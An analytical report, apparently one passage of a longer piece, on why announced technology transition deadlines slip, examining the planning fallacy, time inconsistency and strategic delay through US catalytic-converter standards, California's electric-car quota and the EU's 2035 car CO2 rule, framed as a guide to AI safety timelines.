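# Why announced technology transition deadlines slip, and what that predicts for AI safety timelines

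## What counts as a slipped deadline, and why dates are expected to slip

A technology transition deadline is a date by which a government or company promises to replace a technology, clean it up or make it safe. These deadlines often slip. In 1871 the colony of British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a transcontinental railway reach the west coast by 1881. An economic depression and political changes delayed construction, and workers drove the last spike in 1885. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) recounts the case at the start of its study of why people underestimate how long their own work will take.

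Legislators have set dates for cleaner car exhausts, automatic train brakes and low-sulphur ship fuel, and companies have set them for cutting their own carbon emissions. Both now set dates for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), such as the day a law starts to apply, the day a company must publish a safety document, or the year by which a laboratory hopes to have solved a research problem. Because AI safety dates have only a short record, the longer record of older technologies can serve as a first estimate, provided that "late" means the same thing in every case.

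### Measuring slippage

Here, a deadline has slipped if what was promised is not fully in place by the date first announced. Slippage takes three forms. In a delay, the requirement stays the same but is due later, as with the Canadian railway. In a weakening, less is due by the original date. In an abandonment, whoever set the target withdraws it or stops reporting on it. Abandonment is easy to overlook because companies seldom announce that they have stopped reporting on a target. The forms can also combine. Planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to be complete early in 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973.

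The delay ratio is the time actually taken divided by the time planned, both counted from the day someone set the date. A ratio of 1.0 means on time. The railway took fourteen years against a plan of ten, so its ratio is 14/10, or 1.4. A two-year plan that finished four years late would have a ratio of 6/2, or 3.0, a much worse miss than the railway's even though both were four years late. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal promised a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics. It was in place in 1989, which gives a ratio of 20/7, or about 2.9.

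Slippage should be measured against the first announced deadline. If a regulator extends a five-year deadline by two years and every firm then complies on time, officials may fairly report full compliance, but the transition took seven years instead of five, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio does not capture two of the three forms of slippage. A weakened rule that takes effect on its original date has a ratio of 1.0, and an abandoned target has no ratio. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside a note of what was actually in place.

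Dates also differ in how binding they are. A legal duty binds firms or public bodies under domestic law, and some authority can in principle punish a breach. The EU's AI Act creates duties of this kind, and lawmakers have already moved some of its dates. A treaty duty, such as the Montreal Protocol's call to end ozone-depleting chemicals, binds states to one another. States usually have to turn it into domestic law, and the date can slip again at that stage. A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, and that company can revise it. A forecast binds nobody. The builders of the Channel Tunnel predicted trains by June 1993 and later had to project an opening in May 1994, but the first prediction, though wrong, had not itself created a duty. Public announcements often don't make clear which kind of date they are giving, and a legal deadline may rest on somebody's forecast of what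 engineers can do.

### The planning fallacy

The least cynical explanation for slipped deadlines is that people believe their own schedules. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for a person's confidence that a project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late.

Buehler and colleagues tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for three submission dates: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the day each thesis arrived, so the result did not depend on anyone's memory.

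| Prediction | Average days predicted | Students finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, a delay ratio of about 1.6 against the students' best estimates. This average understates the delay because it excludes four students who still had not finished two semesters later. More than half of the students missed their own worst-case date. Students who predicted a later finish tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the estimates ranked the students well but were consistently too early.

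In another study, the psychologists asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, 7% concerned past projects and 3% concerned possible obstacles. When students recalled an earlier failure, they tended to blame a temporary, outside cause, which made the failure seem irrelevant to the next forecast. The optimism disappeared in an experiment that required students to connect their past experience to the prediction. Outside observers relied more on the past record and predicted completion dates that were too late. Student theses and essays are very different from catalytic converters, but *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites evidence of it across personal, academic and work-related tasks.

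People can be badly wrong about their own speed and still finish on time if the deadline leaves room for the error, which is an important point for legal deadlines. In another of the Waterloo studies, 62 students had schoolwork with a deadline that someone else had set. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but reported finishing in 11.0. Only 38.7% met their own prediction, but 80.6% met the deadline. The planning fallacy therefore predicts missed deadlines mainly where the deadline is itself an optimistic forecast with no slack. If the planning fallacy is the cause, a firm's private schedule should be as optimistic as its public one, and the firm should spend steadily on the work and still finish late, even when nobody has the power to excuse the delay.

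The proposed remedy is to predict how a project will go by looking at how similar projects went. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets it out in three steps. The forecaster first picks a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out how their outcomes were distributed, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

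Flyvbjerg illustrates it with a story of Kahneman's. The members of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel separately estimated how long the job would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, a delay ratio between 3.2 and 5.3 depending on whose estimate one uses. The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge until someone asked.

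Reference class forecasting has limits when applied to new technology. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find when a technology is unfamiliar, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that a forecast based on past cases can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. Kahneman, in remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested using more than one reference class and looking at the statistics of each. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting the forecast afterwards because the new case seems special can bring the old bias back, and would allow adjustments only on strong evidence.

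Flyvbjerg thinks honest optimism explains only some cost overruns. In the transport projects he studied, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, and seventy years of data showed no improvement in accuracy. If poor data were the only problem, forecasters' errors should scatter around zero and shrink as they learned. He argues that optimism explains the bias best where political pressure is low, and that where pressure is high, promoters knowingly understate costs to win approval. Deadlines for regulated industries are usually set under high political pressure.

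### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how a date can slip even when nobody misjudges or conceals anything. Suppose a government does not want houses built on a flood plain and says it will not pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, it then makes sense to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they build, and the government puts up the dams.

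In their two-period version, what people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second, and the best plan takes that influence into account. Once the second period arrives, the earlier choices are fixed, so a government that does what is best from then on no longer has any reason to consider its influence over them. The original plan is therefore "time inconsistent", meaning that it was worth announcing but is not worth carrying out when the time comes. This can happen even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly.

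Andrew Kleit, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the argument to car standards in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988). In his model, a firm can improve its product early, through investment, or at the last minute, at greater expense. An early improvement of size F costs aF² and a late one of size H costs bH², with b larger than a. Society gains v for each unit of improvement. If a = 1, b = 2 and v = 4, the best plan is two units early and one late, so the regulator announces a standard of 3.

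In the first period, the firm decides how much to invest. In the second, the regulator looks at what the firm has done and either enforces the standard or relaxes it, and the firm then makes up any remaining shortfall.

| Early improvement | Regulator's choice | Cost to the firm | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Enforces 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | Enforces 3 | 18 | −6 |
| 0 | Relaxes to 1 | 2 | 2 |

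If the firm has invested nothing, enforcing the standard requires three units of rushed improvement, which cost 18 and bring a gain of 12. Relaxing the standard to 1 costs 2 and brings a gain of 4, so a regulator who cares about the public will relax it. The firm can predict this, and it would rather pay 2 than 6, so it invests nothing. The announcement achieves very little, even though the regulator is competent and well-meaning and the firm never lies about its costs.

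Breitscheidel and Gersbach (2005), in *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms*, explain that a regulator cannot easily punish a firm for failing to invest, because a court cannot easily verify research effort and the firm can always claim that it tried. They suggest taxing a firm that fails to clean up and giving the money to a rival that does, so that a firm that holds out subsidises its competitor.

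Kleit points out that some such standards do hold, although the simple model, taken literally, implies that none ever does. American carmakers complained about the exhaust rules of the 1970s and won some delay, but they eventually installed the equipment. He explains that firms cannot be sure of relief, because the agency that runs the programme prefers to enforce and the president may not be strong enough to overrule it. With the numbers above, a firm that sees a 50% chance of relief still makes 75% of the ideal early investment, and one that sees a 90% chance makes 25%. The president's reputation also matters, because granting relief once shows firms that it is available, and they will then invest nothing before the next date. In Kleit's model this is reason enough to refuse relief when firms have fallen a little short, but not when they have fallen far short. It applies only if another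 deadline follows, which suggests that a single, final deadline is more likely to slip than one in a series.

If this mechanism is at work, firms that expect enforcement should invest more early on than firms that doubt it, even when they face the same law and the same date. *Regulator credibility* quotes a passage on the 1970 Clean Air Act that hints at this: General Motors and Ford invested heavily, while Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect enforcement. Regulators should also tend to grant relief late, when little time remains for anything else. When carmakers petitioned in 1984 and 1985 for easier fuel-economy standards, the government granted relief only as the affected model years began.

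### Strategic delay

Firms usually know compliance costs far better than the regulator does, whereas Kleit assumes that everyone knows them. Firms also have a reason to look less capable than they are. The economist Dennis Yao modelled this in 1988. According to Puller's summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006), Yao found that an industry that decides jointly on its research will invest too little when the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve. The firms' apparent inability then results partly from their own choices, and the regulator cannot tell to what extent.

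From 1969, a legal settlement forbade US automakers to share research on emissions controls. According to *Establishing the State of the Art*, the result was an "information vacuum" in which no one knew where the technology stood. The Environmental Protection Agency had to find out for itself before it could judge the carmakers' requests for more time. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite a related argument that a "cartel of silence" among engineers keeps a government from tightening its rules.

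In Puller's own model, firms may hold back on innovation even when the regulator has full information. A firm that finds a cheaper way to comply invites a stricter standard, which economists call the ratchet effect. In his worked example, a monopolist does no research if the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, and the regulator settles for cutting 77% of the external harm per unit of output, against 90% with commitment. With two competing firms, the problem nearly disappears, and the cut is 97% without commitment and 98% with it. A firm ahead of its rival gains from a strict rule because the rule raises the rival's costs more than its own. Whirlpool, for instance, designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. If the rival can copy most of the technology, the firm loses this advantage and both stop innovating. Puller warns that the figures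 depend on the functions he chose, so they illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size in any real industry.

Strategic delay would show up as a gap between what firms say they can do and what they can do. For example, firms that said compliance was impossible might comply soon after the authorities refuse relief, or an outsider might demonstrate the device they said was unavailable. Costs that turn out lower than the industry claimed are weaker evidence, since engineers sometimes learn faster than they honestly expected. Internal documents are better evidence, when they come to light. Manufacturers who want relief from a rule overstate the difficulty, whereas Flyvbjerg found that promoters who want approval for a railway understate it.

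### What to compare across cases

These theories direct attention to six features of a deadline, and a fair comparison needs all six for every case:

- Is there a penalty, and could anyone bear to use it? A fine that would close down a whole industry is large on paper and may be useless in practice.
- Are there interim milestones, meaning dated and checkable steps before the final date? They expose low investment while there is still time to correct it.
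- Is there an escape clause, a provision written in from the start that lets someone postpone or waive the deadline? The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments had one, a possible one-year suspension.
- Is there an outside dependency, something that the regulated party needs and others must supply, such as chargers, radio spectrum or technical standards? None of the three theories deals with this directly, and it can make a diligent firm late.
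- Does a substitute technology already exist, or is the rule technology-forcing, in the sense that it demands a performance nothing available yet delivers?
- Who has the power to move the date? It need not be the body that runs the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency had planned to ask states for preliminary plans against haze by 1999, until Congress, in a highway bill of 1998, put off the first steps by six to nine years.

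Deadlines that held need the same examination as those that slipped. If eight out of ten missed deadlines had an escape clause, but eight out of ten punctual ones did too, the clauses would tell us nothing about why dates slip. People also remember and write about failures more than successes, so a collection of failures will overstate how often dates move. Some deadlines hold only because they required little. A date that firms met with existing equipment is weaker evidence of the power of deadlines than one they met by inventing something, so the record should include the state of the technology when the date was set as well as the outcome.

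## US car mandates: the 1975 exhaust standards and California's 1998 electric-car quota

Twice in twenty years, American regulators gave carmakers a date for selling something that nobody could yet mass-produce at an acceptable cost. In 1970 Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust pollution from cars of model year 1975. In 1990 California ordered the largest carmakers to start selling cars with no exhaust pollution in 1998. Both dates slipped, but most new American cars still had catalytic converters, the devices needed to meet the 1975 limits, on the original date. By contrast, California dropped the first steps of its quota two years before they were due to begin, then cut the next step by about 95%.

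### Congress writes a date into law

The Senate passed its version of the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments 73 to 0, and the House passed its own 375 to 1 (Schoenbrod, *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes*, 1983). For most sources of pollution, the Act set goals and left the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states to decide who had to cut what. But Congress set the limits for new cars itself. By model year 1975, they had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel, an ingredient of smog) than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976.

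Congress knew that the limits were far beyond the technology of 1970. According to *Implementing the Clean Air Act* (Downing and Brady, 1978), the Nixon administration had proposed the same limits for 1980, and a Senate committee moved them up to 1975. It is unclear why the committee chose 1975. An interviewee from the American Petroleum Institute, not a neutral source, said that committee staff wanted Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief author, to look tougher than the president.

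A carmaker that broke the limits faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost, and could not legally sell a model that had failed its certification test. Americans bought about ten million cars a year, so full enforcement against the whole industry would have meant $100 billion in fines or no new cars. Downing and Brady call this brinkmanship, which works only if the threat is credible, and they were surprised that carmakers took the threat seriously. It was easier to believe if only one firm fell behind. The EPA came to judge requests for more time by whether the industry as a whole could meet the country's basic demand for cars, so a firm that fell behind could not count on an extension if its rivals were ready.

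### The suspension of April 1973

The head of the EPA could delay the 1975 limits once, for one year. He first had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the firms had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, that the applicant had shown the technology to be unavailable, and that a National Academy of Sciences study and other evidence did not indicate otherwise. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces the reasoning of William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head.

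Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester soon followed. After three weeks of hearings, Ruckelshaus refused all five on 12 May. No manufacturer had yet kept a car within the limits for the 50,000 miles the law required, but he thought they still had enough time to do so. The four American firms appealed, and on 10 February 1973 a federal court told him to reconsider.

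The court compared the two mistakes the EPA administrator might make. Wrongly granting a suspension would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year, while wrongly refusing one could stop production and cost jobs across the economy. The court considered the second mistake worse, so it wanted the EPA to be highly confident that the firms could comply and to base that prediction on a sound method. Congress had told the applicants to prove that the technology was unavailable, but the court's reasoning moved much of that burden to the EPA. It also strengthened the case for a suspension when enforcement would do more damage, because the EPA then had to be surer before enforcing.

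By the second round of hearings, in March 1973, the engineering had improved. Six GM test cars had completed 50,000 miles; three met the limits and two came close. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. The National Academy of Sciences expected the complete system to add about $160 to the cost of a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst. The hearings also provided much of the information that *Establishing the State of the Art* describes as lacking.

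Some of the industry's claims looked like strategic delay. Chrysler reported that up to 40% of its catalysts had failed, but it had run them on test cycles designed to overstress the engine, in which components failed about ten times as often as on the road. Its submission included pictures of a badly melted catalyst, which turned out to still be removing 70% of the hydrocarbons and 90% of the carbon monoxide.

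Ruckelshaus was more concerned about the risk of trying to make ten million converters in the first year. To be ready for 1975, firms had committed themselves to factories and tools before they had a final design, and had dropped their usual practice of trying a new part on a few models first. He wrote that he might have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst components, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and W. R. Grace, another supplier, agreed less emphatically, though both stood to lose sales from a delay. Four other suppliers were more confident about their own capacity, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble.

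On 11 April Ruckelshaus suspended the limits for a year and set interim ones. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, and the state's interim limits were strict enough to require a converter on every passenger car, while most models could meet the national interim limits without one. Ford and GM had proposed introducing converters in California first, and Ruckelshaus said he was holding them to that commitment.

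| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| Interim 1975 limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Interim 1975 limit, other states | 1.5 | 15 |

Even the national interim limits were about half those of 1974. In the year Congress had originally chosen, they required 58% of the hydrocarbon cut and 53% of the carbon monoxide cut still needed to meet its standards.

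### How late the standards were

The suspension was meant to last until model year 1976. In June 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress delayed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1977. In March 1975 Russell Train, Ruckelshaus's successor, suspended them for another year, to 1978, because he feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid. By the summer of 1977, carmakers were about to build 1978 models that they could not legally sell. In August, Congress changed the law rather than let the assembly lines shut, moving the original hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the original carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile, first due in 1976, to 1.0 gram per mile by 1981.

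President Nixon had signed the Act on 31 December 1970. A model year starts in about October of the previous year, so the industry originally had 3.75 years to meet the 1975 limits and 4.75 years to meet the 1976 limit.

| Pollutant | Original model year | Original limit in force for all new cars | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | 8.75/3.75 = 2.3 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, or 1983 allowing for waivers | 2.6 or 3.1 |
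| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1996 | 24.75/4.75 = 5.2 |

The EPA let some models exceed the carbon monoxide limit for two more years, which is why there are two ratios. The nitrogen oxide limit was both weakened and delayed. Carmakers met a looser limit in 1981, and the original one returned only with standards phased in between 1994 and 1996.

The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, the year the Nixon administration had originally proposed, and the carbon monoxide limit followed a year later. Much of the slippage therefore reflects Congress's decision to bring the date forward by five years. Choosing 1980 at the start might not have produced the same result, because firms that began serious work early in the decade to meet the 1975 deadline might have waited.

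### Why converters arrived anyway

A catalytic converter sits in the exhaust pipe, where a coating of metals helps turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Ruckelshaus's refusal in 1972 to delay the 1975 standards had a lot to do with its adoption. For eleven months, firms had to act as though the deadline would hold, and Ruckelshaus found that they had made every long-term commitment needed to keep it possible. By the time a delay came, they had already spent much of the money. In Kleit's model, firms hold back when they expect a delay, but here the regulator had first refused one.

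Converters also needed unleaded petrol, which carmakers could not supply. Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and lead ruins the catalyst. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, describes a negotiation between government, oil companies and carmakers that satisfied none of them. The EPA settled it by requiring larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, just before the 1975 models appeared.

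Carmakers put converters on most 1975 cars across the country, well beyond what Ruckelshaus had required. Oil prices had risen sharply since his decision, and because a converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, engineers could tune the engine to use less fuel. By 1981 the favoured design was a three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides.

A market for catalytic converters probably would not have developed without a rule. Johnson quotes two industry figures who opposed going further or doubted that buyers would pay for it. In 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, told fellow engineers that the industry had already done the job, and put the national cost of going further at $10 billion. A year later Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued that individual buyers would not pay extra for emissions control,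 however much society needed it. Myers's point is the stronger evidence, since clean exhaust benefits everyone who breathes the air and the buyer gets almost none of that benefit. The missed 1975 date was part of the rule that created the market. The case cannot show whether an unrealistic date worked better than a strict but feasible one would have.

### California's quota

California's regulators had the catalytic converter in mind when they set a quota for electric cars. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality agency, required the seven largest carmakers in the state to make zero-emission cars 2% of their sales from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (Collantes and Sperling, 2008) reconstructs the decision from public records and about 50 interviews.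 The board's staff had looked at battery cars not long before and found little promise in them. But in January 1990 GM unveiled the Impact, a fast electric two-seater. Staff members who drove it were impressed, and they added the quota late in the drafting of a much larger programme on exhaust and fuels.

The staff chose the 5% and 10% steps to show that the board was committed. They estimated that an electric car would cost about $1,350 more than a petrol one, and $3,500 more at worst, but did not study how many people would buy one. They reasoned that carmakers had called earlier limits impossible and then met them. Collantes and Sperling think the staff underestimated how much electric cars differed from those earlier cases in cost, technical difficulty and appeal to buyers. A driver could hardly notice a catalytic converter, but an electric car of the time had a much shorter range, so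 its maker could comply only if enough customers accepted a different kind of product. An industry interviewee complained that the board was dictating how customers would have to behave.

California's penalty was also much smaller than the one Congress had set, which was too large to use on a whole industry. A firm that fell short would pay $5,000 for each missing car, which at the 2% step came to $100 for every car it sold. California could have collected that without closing anyone down. But by 2000, the board's staff estimated that a full-sized electric car would cost $13,000 to $24,000 more in the near term. On those figures, a carmaker would have lost less by paying the fine than by selling electric cars, unless buyers were willing to pay at least $8,000 extra for one.

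### The repeal of 1996 and what followed

The board had promised to review the quota every two years. For the 1996 review, it asked four battery experts whether the technology would be ready. They reported in December 1995 that only improved lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available for 1998. They said nickel-metal-hydride and lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight, could be in commercial production by 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong.

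In March 1996, after more than 4,000 written comments and almost nine hours of testimony, the California Air Resources Board voted to remove the 2% and 5% steps of its electric-car quota but keep the 10% requirement for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (1996) argues mainly that drivers disappointed by short-range cars could turn against electric cars altogether, and that a failed launch would set the programme back by far more than five years. Critics asked why the board had not lowered the percentages instead. The seven carmakers had told it in confidence that they could build more than 14,000 electric cars a year from 1998, about 70% of the roughly 20,000 that the 2% step implied. The board replied that this was encouraging but did not show that the firms could meet the quota without harming its long-term prospects.

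In place of the early steps, the board signed agreements with each of the seven firms. The firms promised to sell cleaner petrol cars in the rest of the country. Some of these would end up in California, and the board expected this to make up for the lost reductions in smog-forming pollution by 2010. The firms also promised to continue their research, show the board their product plans every two years and put a small number of cars with advanced batteries on the road. *Air Pollution Regulation in California and the Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (Ketchum, 2002) gives that number as 3,750 over three years, or about 1,800 once firms had used their extra credit for better batteries. The firms also agreed to have the capacity to build more if customers wanted them. Carmakers saw no real demand, but supporters pointed to waiting lists and to a survey in northern and central California in which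 only 7% of the likeliest buyers could name an electric model.

The board then weakened the 10% requirement for 2003 as well. In 1998 it began to give partial credit for very clean petrol cars. In September 2000 it surprised even its own staff by voting to keep the basic requirement, but asked them to propose changes. In January 2001 it cut the share that had to be fully zero-emission to 2% and let hybrids and very clean petrol cars supply the rest.

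| Version of the rule | Fully zero-emission cars due in 2003 |
|---|---|
| As adopted in 1990 | About 100,000 |
| Just before January 2001 | 22,000 |
| After January 2001 | 4,450 to 15,450, depending on how firms complied |
| After March 2003 | None, because the start moved to 2005 |

All the figures except those in the last row come from Ketchum, who elsewhere puts the minimum at 4,650. The change in the last row followed a legal challenge, which Collantes describes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* (2005). In January 2002 GM and DaimlerChrysler argued that the credits for hybrids amounted to regulating fuel economy, which only the federal government may do. The board had added those credits to make the rule easier to meet. Court injunctions blocked the rule for 2003 and 2004. The board removed the references to fuel efficiency, moved the start to 2005, and let firms meet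 the strictest part by building their share of 250 hydrogen fuel-cell cars by 2008. The carmakers then dropped their suits.

### What the reviews did to expectations

GM's senior managers expected from the start to have chances to negotiate the percentages down. Collantes and Sperling found that the reviews, held every two years, were one of several concessions that softened the company's opposition in 1990. The reviews let the car and oil industries leave the quota for later and concentrate on exhaust and fuel rules that would affect them sooner. The oil industry's main trade groups didn't campaign hard against the quota until the 1996 review. The board might not have adopted the quota so easily without the reviews, but the firms that accepted it did so partly because they didn't expect to have to meet it in full.

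Carmakers had good reason to treat each new date in California's electric-car quota as negotiable. The changes of 1996, 1998, 2001 and 2003 all made the near-term requirement easier to meet, and the board's September 2000 vote to keep the quota lasted only four months. The board often raised its long-term requirements at the same time, and its 2001 changes increased the overall quota to 16% by 2018. The 1970 Clean Air Act let a regulator postpone the exhaust deadline only once, and only for firms that had made good-faith efforts to meet it, whereas California's reviews did not make relief depend on effort.

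It is harder to show whether this reduced investment. GM did put an electric car on the market, and the industry's planned capacity for 1998 was substantial. The effect may have been greater on battery companies, which had to rely on the California Air Resources Board's dates to raise money. Developers told the expert panel in 1995 that the quota had been instrumental in attracting investors, and Collantes notes that a weaker quota therefore threatened their work. The board conceded that some of these businesses might doubt its commitment and give up. In 2003 Menahem Anderman, a battery expert who advised the board, reported that work on electric-car batteries had generally declined over the previous three years, but high costs and weak sales could explain that decline just as well.

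The reviews were useful in that the battery panel gave the board an independent view of what engineers could do. A regulator with no power to respond to that view would have had to enforce a date that its own experts thought too early. But every review of the technology was also a negotiation over what carmakers were required to do.

### Did the quota fail?

Critics of the quota can point out that by 2003 the large carmakers had stopped making battery-electric cars. Even the upper end of the board's 1990 estimate of their extra cost was only a quarter of what its staff found ten years later. Battery-electric cars did not pass 10% of new-car sales in California until about 2022. Measured from 1990, that gives a delay ratio of about 2.6, which is generous to the quota because it counts sales rather than the legal duty, which never returned in its original form. The board also calculated that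 cleaner petrol cars could replace the lost emission reductions, which weakens the case that the quota was necessary if the aim was clean air.

Those who think the quota helped bring about later electric cars start with the research funded because of it. The battery developers' testimony supports them, but it deserves some caution because the rule brought the developers money. Catalyst suppliers, by contrast, had argued in 1973 for a delay that would reduce their sales. Collantes and Sperling found less self-interested evidence inside GM, where the Impact's supporters welcomed the quota because it helped them justify further spending. The Impact is also linked to Tesla through Alan Cocconi, one of its engineers, who went on to found AC Propulsion. AC Propulsion's electric sports car inspired Tesla's founders, who licensed the company's technology.

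The quota's tradable credits provide the best evidence. Firms that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell their surplus credits to firms that fell short. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned $68 million from these credits and reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. Without the credits it would have made a loss. But this money came from the smaller quota that survived the revisions, in years when carmakers had to comply. It shows how much an enforced rule could help a new company, but is weak evidence of the value of the missed 1998 date.

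Much of the disagreement is about how much batteries would have improved without the quota. Tesla's first car ran on thousands of lithium-ion cells of the kind used in laptops, and makers of phones and computers would have paid to improve those cells even if California had never acted. The board's own staff had expected the electronics industry to drive much of the progress. Anderman predicted in 2003 that better batteries for hybrids would make electric-car batteries cheaper, and because hybrids had become one way to comply, the quota deserves some indirect credit. Catalytic converters had no such second market, so the case that a missed date still achieved something is strong for the exhaust standards. It is only moderate for the quota, whose early dates probably produced some prototypes, skills and battery research. The later growth came more from enforced credits and from batteries developed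 for other products.

### The 2035 rule

In August 2022 the board adopted a far more ambitious successor to the quota. It required zero-emission cars, including a limited share of plug-in hybrids, to make up 35% of sales in model year 2026, 68% in 2030 and all of them in 2035. As with every such rule, California needed a federal waiver to enforce it, because US law otherwise stops states from setting their own standards for new cars. Ruckelshaus had used this waiver power in 1973 to make the state a testing ground for converters. The EPA granted the waiver for the 2035 rule in December 2024.

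Congress then voted to cancel the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets it overturn recent federal rules by a simple majority. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both advised that the law did not cover such waivers. President Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025, ending California's authority to enforce the quota. California and ten other states sued the same day, and the governor told the board to start work on a replacement.

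California had not moved its own date, and no expert panel had reported that carmakers would miss it. A resolution of this kind contains a single sentence of disapproval and no finding about technology. It also bars the EPA from granting substantially the same permission again unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

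## The phase-out of new petrol and diesel cars in the EU and the UK

On 27 October 2022, two months after California adopted its 2035 rule, negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed that new cars and vans in the EU would emit no carbon dioxide (CO2) from their exhausts from 2035. Unlike American regulators in 1970 and 1990, they were not waiting for an invention, because battery-electric cars already made up 12% of new car sales in the EU. Even so, the EU has eased its first interim target, and in December 2026 it was close to weakening the 2035 target, eight years before it falls due. The UK delayed its own date by five years and later restored it, but kept yearly sales quotas in force throughout.

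### How the EU rule works

The EU limits the average CO2 that each carmaker's new cars emit per kilometre, with some adjustment for the cars' weight. It does not directly ban petrol and diesel engines.

| Years | Average limit for new cars, grams per kilometre | Cut from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 93.6 | 15% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 49.5 | 55% |
| From 2035 | 0 | 100% |

A battery-electric car counts as having zero emissions and an ordinary petrol car can't reach that, so a limit of zero works as a ban. Vans have the same steps, except that their 2030 cut is 50%.

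A firm that exceeds its limit pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registered that year. A maker of one million cars that missed by five grams would owe €475 million. Unlike the American fine of 1970, this one grows with the size of the miss, so the EU can fine a firm that misses slightly without putting it out of business. Firms can also form a pool, which regulators treat as a single carmaker. In practice, firms above their limits pay firms below theirs to pool with them.

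The average new car sold in the EU in 2023 emitted about 107 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If that had not changed by 2025, carmakers would have owed fines of nearly €1,300 a car, or about €13.5 billion across the whole market. In September 2024 Luca de Meo, who then led both Renault and the European carmakers' association, warned of €15 billion in fines if electric sales stayed at the same level. His figure was about right for a market that made no progress, but it was not a forecast of what firms would actually owe.

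The Parliament's Environment Committee approved the 2035 deal by 47 votes to 30, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement with EU Council over CO2 emissions for new cars*. Germany then held up the governments' final approval until March 2023, when it won a promise of an exemption for cars that run only on synthetic fuels. The law also required a full review in 2026, much as California had promised to review its quota. The Commission, the EU's executive, later brought the EU review forward to 2025.

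### The 2025 step

In April 2025, three months into the first year of the new limit, the Commission proposed letting firms meet it on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of in each year. Parliament approved the change under an urgent procedure on 8 May, by 458 votes to 101 with 14 abstentions. Its statement on the vote, *CO2 emissions*, presents the change as support for an industry facing rapid technological change and growing competition. The governments accepted the same text, which is now law.

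Suppose a firm with a limit of 93.6 grams averages 100 in 2025 and 95 in 2026. If it sells the same number of cars each year, it must cut its average to 85.8 in 2027. The total it may emit over the three years has not changed, so for a firm that catches up, the change delays the requirement without weakening it. Lawmakers set the step in April 2019, which gave firms 6.7 years to the end of the first year of measurement. They now have up to 8.7 years, a delay ratio of 1.3.

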